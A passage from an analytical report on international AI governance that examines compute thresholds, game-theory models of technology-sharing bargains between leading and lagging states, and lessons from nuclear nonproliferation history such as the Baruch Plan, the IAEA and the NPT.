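By 2026 some of those models fell below the threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of the models below that figure set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

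Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Some of the gains come from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A state that received model weights could improve them in a similar way. The draft superintelligence treaty tries to prevent this with a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training.

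Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. The company has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The lower threshold would cover more models but would be harder to enforce, because the hidden site in the example could complete a 10²⁵ run in one month, compared with almost ten months for 10²⁶.

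On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covered only most Claude models, so the most capable ones could have used more compute. Nesov argued that what matters for an agreement is how much compute dangerous capabilities need. Nobody has established that amount, and it falls as algorithms improve.

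Compute is still very important to AI companies. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute, including infrastructure, at almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. A single training run can be a small part of that spending. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. Companies also need compute to serve customers and to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

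Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling compute alone would therefore make progress about 37% faster. Tadepalli concludes that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. This favours rules that limit research compute.

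Chips are therefore a useful control point, but the size of the largest training run is a poor measure of how a state uses them. An agreement could instead count all the compute a state holds, including what it uses for experiments. Inspectors would have to look well beyond the leading frontier developers, because together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

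### Five challenges and the replies to them

GovAI identifies five challenges for benefit sharing, none of which it considers fatal.

Sharing may be redundant if AI spreads through the market anyway. Prices have fallen, and anyone with a good internet connection can download capable models. But about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription, at $20 a month, cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. In a safety bargain, the supplier can also offer something the market does not, such as a large amount of compute or early use of a frontier model.

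It may also be politically unworkable, because companies and governments would have to give up money or an advantage, and rich countries often break such promises. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. GovAI's most practical suggestion is to start with measures that also benefit the giver, such as loans that help poorer countries buy American AI. Companies could also make promises before they become expensive to keep. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, they would commit to donating part of any extremely large profits. OpenAI's record gives some reason to doubt such promises, since it began with a cap on investors' returns and was reportedly planning to abandon the cap by early 2025.

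Wider access to AI can add to its risks by helping people misuse it or by bringing in competitors who neglect safety to catch up. Suppliers can reduce these risks by choosing carefully what to share. Internet cables and specialised tools for medicine or farming are fairly safe to share, though a farming tool will not persuade a state to give up its own frontier programme. Hosted access lets the supplier keep its safeguards in place.

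Geopolitical rivalry also limits sharing. As export controls show, leading states will be least willing to share AI when it matters most to their security. A supplier could leave out the capabilities most relevant to national security, though GovAI concedes that the remainder might not be worth much. A more promising approach is to share things that also protect the supplier, such as satellite-tracking data. AI that detects disease outbreaks or defends computer networks might qualify if the supplier can separate its defensive uses from its offensive ones.

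Finally, powerful states could use sharing to coerce weaker ones. A government might restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then demand concessions for lifting the restrictions. Or it might wait until another country's public services depended on a hosted model, then threaten to cut off access in an unrelated dispute. GovAI recommends that recipients help design any arrangement and that there be ways to hold suppliers to their promises. An agreement could, for example, list the safety breaches that justify a cut-off and let an independent body decide whether one has occurred. Recipients could also keep the weights of an older model as a fallback, although this would make it harder to penalise them for breaking the safety rules.

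## Why might sharing technology work where payments or bans would not?

A state that gives up its own frontier programme in return for technology has to trust the supplier to keep sharing, and no court can make a great power keep its word. The agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave them worse off. In their working paper *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager use game theory to work out when such an agreement could exist. They find that sharing technology can sustain an agreement in some cases where cash cannot, but often only if the lagging party is neither too close to the leader nor too far behind.

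### The race and the bargain

Stafford and Trager imagine two states developing one kind of AI. Each has a stock of discoveries, and the leader starts with more of them. The same steps repeat in every period:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1 unit.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making one discovery. It also has a fixed chance of causing a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals can misuse, which harms both states equally.
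3. Any discovery that neither state had before may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation and ends the race. Neither state knows in advance how many discoveries this will take.
4. The state that is ahead decides how many of its extra discoveries to share.

A discovery yields a fixed benefit in every later period. The leader gets all of it if only the leader has the discovery, and each state gets half if both have it. The first state to reach transformative AI also wins a prize in every later period, and the other state suffers a loss in each of those periods.

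Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps its newest work to itself, including transformative AI when it arrives.

The states enforce the deal with a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger. If the leader ever withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard does any research, both states go back to competing permanently. The threat is credible because competing is each state's best choice once it expects the other to compete.

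Both states can gain from the deal. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer failures because only one of them tries out new technology.

### A worked example

In one of the paper's examples, research leads to a discovery 40% of the time, and one new discovery in ten is transformative. Each state that does research causes both states an expected 0.25 units of harm per period through failures. A discovery is worth 0.9 units per period. The winner of the race gains 1 unit per period and the loser loses 4. A payoff that arrives one period later is worth 95% as much.

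At that rate, receiving 1 unit every period forever is worth 20 units in total. Sharing a discovery lowers the leader's income by 0.45 units per period, or 9 in total. Winning the race instead of losing it is worth 5 units per period, or 100 in total. The leader can therefore share quite often and still be better off if a race would carry a serious risk of defeat.

That risk depends on how far behind the laggard starts. If both states do research until the end, a laggard that starts one discovery behind will reach transformative AI first about 35% of the time. The figure falls to 24% if it starts two behind and 17% if it starts three behind.

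The values below come from applying the paper's rules to these numbers. They exclude what each state already earns from older discoveries. The leader's values are for just after it makes a discovery, when it can either share an older discovery or withhold it and start a race with the gap one step larger.

| Gap | Laggard accepts the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
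|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 24.9 | The laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 28.2 | 27.3 | Both keep the deal |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 | The leader withholds |

With a gap of 1, the laggard prefers racing to the deal. With a gap of 2, both states are better off with the deal. With a gap of 3 or more, the laggard would accept the deal, but the leader is no longer worried enough to keep sharing.

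At a gap of 2, the leader gains less than 1 unit by sharing, so a small change in any of the numbers could end the deal. Stafford and Trager find that other combinations allow cooperation over a wider range of gaps. Nobody counts real discoveries this way, so we can't use the example to work out how many months should separate the United States and China.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests judging an agreement by how much the first state to break it improves its chance of winning the race. By that standard, the deal at a gap of 2 restrains the leader much more than the laggard. Breaking it raises the laggard's chance of winning from zero to 24%, but lowers the leader's from 100% to 83%. The leader would break it only to keep the income from discoveries it would otherwise have shared.

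Lower stakes can prevent a deal. If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, the laggard becomes willing to accept the deal even at a gap of 1. But the leader now has less to lose, so it withholds its discoveries at every gap and both states race.

GovAI notes that some analysts hope to ease an AI race by making defeat seem less harmful, which is a common reason for sharing. In the example, however, making defeat less harmful removes the leader's reason to share. But Stafford and Trager assume that research is equally dangerous whatever the stakes. A state that is less afraid of losing may take more care, so a low-stakes race could be safer than a high-stakes one.

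Cooperation also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If it is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up on its own, and the leader has no need to share anything. If it is very high, neither state will hold back, and no deal is possible whatever the gap between them. The pattern in the table, where cooperation depends on a moderate gap, appears when the value is between these extremes, discoveries come quickly, few of them are transformative, and the stakes are high.

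If accidents are damaging enough, the leader will share its technology even with a laggard that has almost no chance of catching up, simply to keep it from having one.

### Why a ban may not be enough

If the leader asked the laggard to stop its research and offered nothing in return, the laggard would refuse. With the numbers in the example, a laggard two discoveries behind would value stopping at −37.4 and racing at −4.7. Even with no hope of winning, it would gain about 3.4 units of benefit per period from its research, at a cost of 1.25, including the harm from its own failures.

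If both states stopped research under a ban, each would get a payoff of zero. The laggard would welcome that, but the leader would refuse because it expects to gain about 25 units from a race at a gap of 2. Sharing helps because it lets the leader continue its research while giving the laggard a reason to stop.

The leader's refusal depends on failures being mild. In the model, they hurt both states but never end the game, whereas a real catastrophe might. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two AI firms that would both permanently lose their profits in a disaster. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and the risk appears when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms can change speed at any time, and they don't pay each other or share anything.

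When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can keep to a safe pace without outside help. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or a safe pace can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes a safe pace easier to sustain, but the firms may still race even if safety knowledge grows almost as fast as they can advance.

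Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, governments that feared a disaster enough would not need a technology reward, an assumption also built into the draft superintelligence treaty. The reward would be most useful where governments see some shared danger but still expect to gain from getting ahead.

### Why payments can unravel

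The simplest alternative to sharing is for the leader to pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment does not work, because the laggard can take the money and resume its research. Regular payments solve that problem, but the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard makes none, so the gap grows and the laggard's threat to race weakens.

Suppose a leader pays a laggard not to race, and the laggard would abandon any race once it was ten discoveries behind. When the gap reaches ten, the leader can stop paying without consequences. The laggard expects this, so it does better to start racing earlier, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that too and stops paying even earlier. Each state has a reason to break the deal before the other does, and if both reason this way, they will never agree to the deal.

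Under a technology-sharing agreement, the gap between the leader and the laggard does not grow. The laggard is as dangerous a competitor after twenty discoveries as it was at the start, so the leader still has the same reason to keep its promise.

Payments can still work if discoveries are rare. The laggard can then expect many payments before the gap becomes too wide, so the deal may be worth accepting even though the payments will eventually end. Stafford and Trager find that cash and technology-sharing deals are both possible for some combinations of values, while only cash works for others. A growing gap also helps by making an unexpected event less likely to tempt the laggard back into the race.

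Sharing technology works better than paying cash when ordinary discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is a long way off. AI seems to meet the first condition, but the second is much more doubtful. The argument is weaker if transformative AI is likely within a few years.

The comparison with cash also bears on what a leader should share. Stafford and Trager mention in passing that a leader could let the laggard use a technology without explaining how it works, which they treat as compensation, like money. Hosted access is one example. The leader can easily withdraw it, but the recipient learns little that would help it restart its own programme, so its threat to race fades as it would under a cash deal.

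Suppliers would therefore rather provide something they can take back, while recipients are safer with chips and knowledge they can keep. A deal could combine the two by giving recipients hosted access to the newest models and permanently transferring older technology. The leader in the model does something similar when it hands over an old discovery for each new one.

### Cheating in secret

In the model so far, each state can see whether the other is complying. Stafford and Trager test this assumption with two other versions, in which one state cannot check on the other.

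In the hidden-research version, the laggard can keep researching in secret while receiving the leader's technology. It never falls further behind than it was at the start, even if its research goes badly, and it may reach transformative AI first if the research goes well. But it cannot fully use its secret discoveries without revealing them, and any failure it causes exposes the programme and ends the deal.

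Under some parameter values, the laggard gains from cheating, so the leader refuses to share. But the laggard gains little from cheating if transformative AI is a long way off, or if failures are likely or very damaging. Research also costs money, and some laggards would rather accept free technology than pay for a small chance of winning, even if nobody could catch them cheating.

Stafford and Trager also argue that large-scale cheating would be hard to hide because it requires hiring people and acquiring resources. A little undetected research might even help, since it could persuade a reluctant laggard to join without alarming the leader. The first argument is weaker for AI now than when they made it, because better methods have reduced the computing power a secret programme needs.

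In the hidden-discoveries version, the laggard cannot see when the leader makes a discovery, so it cannot insist on receiving one older discovery for each new one. Instead, the leader promises to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals.

The deal can now fail through bad luck. A leader with a 40% chance of a discovery each period will go five periods without one about 8% of the time. If it keeps sharing during such a spell, its lead shrinks, and eventually it may have nothing left to give. The laggard cannot tell an unlucky leader from a dishonest one, so it starts to race. The deal is still possible when discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and any one of them is unlikely to be transformative.

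These results show that a technology-sharing agreement may not need perfect inspection, but not that it could work with none, because in each version one of the two states can still see what the other is doing.

### Other states, paused research and risky transfers

Some of the model's other assumptions are harder to defend, such as that there are only two states. If a third state continues its research, the leader is no longer certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard may have given up its own programme without making the world much safer. With several laggards, the leader could also be ahead of them by different amounts. A bargain that suits a close rival may offer too much to a distant one, which would not have posed a threat anyway. Stafford and Trager interpret the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a similar deal between two groups of states, but they leave a model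 with more players for later work.

They also assume that a state can stop its research completely and later resume at the same speed. Stopping is difficult because AI research also happens outside large data centres. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on more capable models and ban research into ways of making AI chips that inspectors cannot track. They suggest that governments begin with the funding and publication of research, arguing that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This would work less well on researchers whose government was secretly paying them to continue.

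A laggard may also find it difficult to restart. If its best engineers leave during the pause, its threat to race will be less convincing than when it signed, and the leader may stop sharing.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries stop advancing their most capable AI but keep adding chips. In the model, as computing power grows, a country that secretly breaks the agreement can make up lost ground faster each month, leaving the other less time to respond.

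In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause but only 5.7 months by the end of the second year. Monitoring has to become more intensive as this time shrinks, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

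These numbers come from a scenario and are not estimates of what either country can do. But they suggest a weakness in the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe, where the leader keeps its lead at a fixed number of discoveries. If growing computing power makes each discovery quicker, the laggard can close the same gap in less time, so a lead that once persuaded it to cooperate may no longer deter it from racing.

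Gan also assumes that the follower learns a lot from the leader without permission. At the start of the example, 81% of the follower's progress comes from methods that spread from the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, by contrast, knowledge reaches the follower only when the leader chooses to share it. The more a follower can learn from publications, former employees and distillation, the less it needs a deal, and the less the leader can punish it by withholding technology.

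Finally, Stafford and Trager assume that shared technology causes no failures, because the leader has already tested it and can pass on the lessons. This is reasonable for something like a well-understood method for detecting software faults, but less so for a general-purpose model or a large shipment of chips, which a recipient may use in ways the supplier never tested.

The worked example is very sensitive to this assumption. Research by one state causes 0.25 units of expected harm per period and produces a discovery 40% of the time, so each new discovery comes with about 0.63 units of expected harm. If each shared discovery caused the leader even 0.17 units of harm, roughly a quarter as much, the leader would stop sharing at a gap of 2, and the deal would then fail at every gap.

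### Does a smaller gap make a race safer?

The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* keeps the gap between the two states constant, but a real transfer of technology could narrow it. Any danger from a narrower gap would matter most if the deal later broke down and the states resumed competing.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines this with a model in which two states compete to deploy a risky technology. As they learn more, they can build more powerful versions, or build the same version more safely. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait to learn more. Each state prefers winning to losing, and losing to a shared disaster.

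A laggard will wait to deploy if it can tolerate defeat or if its technology is too poor to give it a reasonable chance of winning. If such a laggard catches up, the overall risk rises because it becomes willing to deploy. But a laggard that hates losing and has technology good enough to win may gamble on a version it barely understands. Catching up reduces the risk in this case, because the laggard can then deploy something just as powerful more safely.

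By sharing knowledge, a leader could therefore make a desperate and capable rival safer but a patient one more dangerous. With three states, the safest arrangement is sometimes two leaders and one laggard, which would mean helping one state catch up but not the other. Reducing hostility never increases the risk in the main model, and the three researchers suggest that building trust may be better policy than trying to adjust the gap.

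*Safety Not Guaranteed* also suggests that safety knowledge, which usually looks like the easiest thing to share, can make a disaster more likely. In the paper's example, hostility is fairly low and the most powerful version of a technology has a 21% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it at the limit of its knowledge. Neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both choose a safer version if they draw level. If a safety advance cuts the risk to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage of the race, and the overall chance of a disaster rises.

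A large enough improvement in safety would still reduce the danger. A small one would too if the states were already deploying their riskiest technology, because better safety could not then tempt them to deploy it. AI companies that release each new model soon after training it may be closer to this second case. A government that was holding back a dangerous military system because it did not trust the technology would be a better example of the case where the improvement has to be large.

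Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about close races. In their model, each state starts with a fixed level of capability and gives up some of it for safety. They call a race decisive if a small lead in the remaining capability makes a state much more likely to win.

In the extreme case, the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capabilities. The probability that the winner deploys its technology safely is the gap in capability divided by the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. If hostility is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the winner has a 50% chance of deploying safely. Cutting the gap to 0.09 reduces that chance to 10%, because the leader has to give up almost all its safety margin to stay ahead.

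The two models' conclusions differ partly because knowledge has a different effect in each. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that learns more can do the same thing more safely, and it can delay acting until it has learned even more. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, greater capability helps a state win, and the state chooses how careful to be only once.

Which model fits better could depend on the reward. Sharing testing methods and operating experience may help a hostile laggard take fewer risks, while shipping it a large number of chips will mostly make the race closer.

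Sharing with more states also creates a problem of shared responsibility. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which either the winner's or the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Each state then invests less in safety, because its rival gets part of the benefit and its own care cannot prevent an accident elsewhere. A bargain that gives the laggard powerful technology without limiting its use would make this worse.

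### When does it help to reveal capabilities?

A technology-sharing agreement requires both sides to reveal something about what they can do. Otherwise the leader would not know how much to offer, and the laggard would not know whether the offer was fair.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing each other's progress can make a race between states either safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap between them have less reason to cut corners on safety, because the laggard is unlikely to win and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. States that discover they are almost level may abandon safety to get ahead. When hostility is set to 0.9 in the model, openness reduces the overall risk unless the race is highly decisive.

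The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the first possibility. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without proving what they had, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Reliable information might have prevented some of the build-up, but the United States kept building after it learned the truth, and built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

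The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 shows the other possibility. It revealed that the race was close and that the Soviet Union was ahead. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he now gave it priority, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it, because other rivalries and domestic politics also affected what both governments did.

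Openness is more useful when states can respond to each other over time. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer a firm can hide a broken promise, the larger the lead it can build before its rival finds out, and the more tempting it is to cheat. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues leaves out this effect because each state makes a single decision, so it cannot reward honesty or punish cheating.

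The danger is therefore greatest if two closely matched states reveal their capabilities before they have agreed on anything. Each would learn that it could win the race by being slightly less cautious, and neither would yet have a deal to lose. This is another reason for states to begin with small, reversible steps and open more of their laboratories only as the exchange grows.

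## What did the nuclear bargain trade, and why did states accept it?

Between 1946 and 1968, governments tried several ways of sharing the benefits of nuclear energy while limiting its military use. The last of these, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is still in force. Scholars disagree about whether its promise of civilian technology persuaded any states to join. It seems to have persuaded some, but mainly after suppliers began threatening to withhold technology from states that stayed out.

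### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report for the US State Department. They thought inspections alone could not stop states from making bombs. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. States would keep civilian reactors, and the authority would supply the fuel.

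*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes two safety features of this plan. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be at a great disadvantage if the arrangement broke down. It would also "denature" the fuel to make it useless for weapons. This is not technically possible, but the experts believed it was.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, presented a harsher version that June. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the process while losing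 little.

A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and each government would punish violations under its own laws. The United States, the only country with bombs, would have had to disarm almost immediately.

In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then both superpowers were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would probably have failed for any of several reasons, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

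The order of the steps would have been a problem even between friendlier governments. Baruch wanted the laggard to take the first big risk, and Gromyko wanted the leader to take it. Stafford and Trager model a bargain in which the two states make many small exchanges, so neither risks much at any one step.

The Soviet Union also had little reason to stop developing a bomb. It tested its first in August 1949, only three years after Baruch's speech, and in 1946 nobody knew how much civilian nuclear energy would be worth.

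### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

President Eisenhower's proposal of December 1953 was much more modest. The nuclear powers would donate uranium and fissionable material, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and allocate it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower said the plan could start small and avoid the suspicion that any attempt at worldwide inspection would cause (Eisenhower Library, *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations*, 1953).

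Hatz, in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, describes the initiative as a grand bargain in which states accepted oversight and limits on weapons work in return for peaceful nuclear technology. This describes the system that grew out of Eisenhower's speech better than the speech itself, because Eisenhower did not ask recipients to renounce nuclear weapons. He wanted the existing nuclear powers to give up some of their bomb material. NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021) also says the original aim was to reduce the threat from arsenals that could destroy most of America's major cities. Hatz adds that the programme helped the United States strengthen its technological leadership and contain Soviet influence.

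The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with two tasks. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

When a state asks the International Atomic Energy Agency for fuel, equipment or expertise, the agency's Board of Governors considers whether the plan is useful and safe. The state then promises not to use the help for military purposes and accepts safeguards, which are accounting and inspections used to check whether anyone is diverting civilian material to weapons. If the state breaks the agreement and fails to correct the problem, the board can suspend the help, ask for the equipment and material back, and report the state to the Security Council.

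The agency's promotion of nuclear technology gives states a reason to let inspectors in, but it may also make the agency reluctant to accuse a state whose nuclear industry it is supposed to support. Recipients have some protection against unfair treatment. The most advanced nuclear states have reserved seats on the board, but all the members elect the rest, mostly by region. The agency also may not attach political or economic conditions to its assistance that conflict with its statute.

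These safeguards covered only the agency's own projects and whatever else states asked it to inspect, so a government could run an inspected reactor next to an uninspected one. Eisenhower's bank of material remained small, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers.

### What the treaty promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It allows only the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to have such weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets out the main exchange in three articles.

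Under Article II, all other members promise not to make nuclear weapons, receive them from anyone or seek help in making them.

Under Article III, those members accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, which closes the gap in the agency's statute. Suppliers may sell to states outside the treaty if safeguards cover the material involved. An outsider could therefore buy nuclear technology and face fewer inspections than a member.

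Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as states obey the treaty's ban on spreading weapons. All parties promise to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those able to help must also co-operate in developing civilian nuclear energy, especially in member states without nuclear weapons, and consider the needs of poorer regions.

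The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty, but states without nuclear weapons pressed them for more inducements, according to a set of reviews of research on the treaty's origins (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015, *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8*). The superpowers' draft of August 1967 recognised a right to use nuclear energy and to exchange information about it. Mexico proposed that states able to help should have a duty to do so. In January 1968 the superpowers agreed to a vaguer commitment to "co-operate in contributing", and they later added equipment and materials to the exchange. The treaty sets no amount, price or date for this help.

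Article V made the more specific promise that nuclear-armed states would provide nuclear explosions for peaceful uses, under international observation and without charging for research and development. Engineers in the 1960s hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and mines, but a device that can do this is also a bomb. Under Article V, the customer would get the benefit without the technology, as with hosted access to an AI model. No state ever used this service, and interest in such explosions later faded.

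Article VI also requires all parties to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons saw this commitment as part of what they were owed in return for not acquiring them. At the first review conference in 1975, they criticised the lack of progress on disarmament.

No article of the treaty stops suppliers from helping outsiders, so Article IV on its own gave states little reason to join.

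### Was it a technology bargain?

Stafford and Trager regard the treaty as a real example of the bargain they describe. But the political scientist Dane Swango, drawing on American diplomatic records, argued in 2014 that governments had no shared understanding that they were making such a trade.

According to Gavin and colleagues, Swango mainly argues that the United States gave up very little. It was already exporting civilian nuclear technology, it continued to choose its customers according to its broader interests, and it could offer similar help to states that stayed out of the treaty. The promise also appealed most to states without a nuclear industry, which worried Washington least. States that could already make a bomb needed less help, and some feared having to share technology with competitors.

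Gavin and colleagues emphasise other reasons for the treaty's success. Both superpowers wanted to keep even their own allies from getting the bomb. They could threaten to sanction a state that tried, or promise to defend one that did not.

One episode from before 1970 does suggest that technology had some influence. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were planning a joint company to enrich uranium, later called Urenco. The United States supported the plan partly because it thought West Germany would then be more likely to sign the treaty. But this was a separate arrangement between allies, and Article IV did not require it.

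Gibbons (2019) finds in *Supply to Deny* that nuclear assistance was an effective way to persuade individual states to join nonproliferation agreements. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers made their assistance conditional on joining. Gibbons and Swango are partly describing different periods, because the negotiators promised assistance without an effective condition and the suppliers added one about six years later.

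*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) traces this change in Italy, Japan and South Korea, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. At first the United States put almost no pressure on them. In 1969 President Nixon ordered officials not to push other countries to ratify, and in 1972 he told Japan's prime minister that Japan "might take its time" to worry its potential enemies.

India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Five days later the US government ordered a review of its policy on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Canada began to reconsider its nuclear exports.

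Some Italian officials thought their country would be better off outside the treaty, where it could keep buying fuel and face fewer inspections. They sought a waiver that would satisfy suppliers without ratification. But in March 1975 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, said Canada would seriously consider Italy's request for uranium only after Italy ratified the treaty. American officials hinted that loans for Italian reactors might also depend on ratification. Italy ratified within two months. Its prime minister, Aldo Moro, explained that suppliers had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification".

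In Japan, opponents of the treaty pointed out that the United States was planning to sell reactors to Egypt and Israel, which had not ratified it either. This argument became much weaker when the United States demanded inspections of all nuclear facilities in both countries and the sales stalled. American officials also told Japan that membership would make nuclear trade easier, and the administration made clear that it no longer held Nixon's view. Japan ratified the treaty in June 1976.

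South Korea wanted a power reactor and a research reactor from Canada. In January 1975 Canada said that the power reactor depended on South Korea ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Korea could not have obtained the research reactor without ratification either. South Korean ministers recommended acceptance later that month, and the country ratified the treaty in April. Many scholars credit pressure from the US Congress over a loan, but O'Mahoney finds that President Park Chung Hee had decided to ratify before Congress acted in March.

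These cases are good evidence that conditional supply could influence a state's decision. But all three countries were American allies that wanted nuclear power and had already signed the treaty, so they were easier to persuade than a hostile state would have been. Ratification did not guarantee compliance either, since South Korea continued a secret weapons programme until December 1976. O'Mahoney also notes that no supplier had to carry out its threat, because all three states gave way. Statistical comparisons of how much help members and non-members received could miss this influence.

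### Why suppliers had to act together

In the mid-1970s France and West Germany were trying to win customers away from the United States by offering looser safeguards and sensitive technology, including plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel to extract plutonium. Both processes can supply civilian reactors or bombs.

If one supplier insists on inspecting all of a customer's nuclear sites and another asks to inspect only the reactor it sells, a customer that dislikes inspections will buy from the second. The first supplier loses the sale without making anyone safer, so it has a reason to relax its terms next time.

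The main suppliers began meeting in London in 1975 to prevent this, and their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes it as an informal group of states that voluntarily agree on guidelines for nuclear exports. The group's members argue that conditions on supply help stop buyers from diverting technology to weapons or uninspected plants.

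The Soviet Union supported the idea early, but France, which was outside the treaty, hesitated. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, complained that the Western European allies had caused the most trouble. The Americans also objected to West Germany's 1975 agreement to sell Brazil reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant. West Germany refused to cancel the agreement, but under American pressure the project slowed and most of it never went ahead.

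France later restricted its own exports and came to oppose the Brazilian deal too, largely for commercial reasons, according to Gavin and colleagues. This suggests that such a group can hold together because a supplier that has given up a profitable kind of sale does not want a competitor to take the business.

In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group began requiring buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material as a condition of major exports. This finally gave members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a clear advantage over most outsiders. But in September 2008, at the request of the United States, the group exempted India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested more nuclear weapons in 1998.

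In return for the exemption, India agreed to separate its civilian and military programmes, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. Supporters could argue that the deal put more reactors under inspection, and that India had not violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it had never signed it. But India kept its weapons, and imported fuel let it save more of its own uranium for military use. States that had renounced nuclear weapons to gain access to technology could now see a large country get that access without renouncing them.

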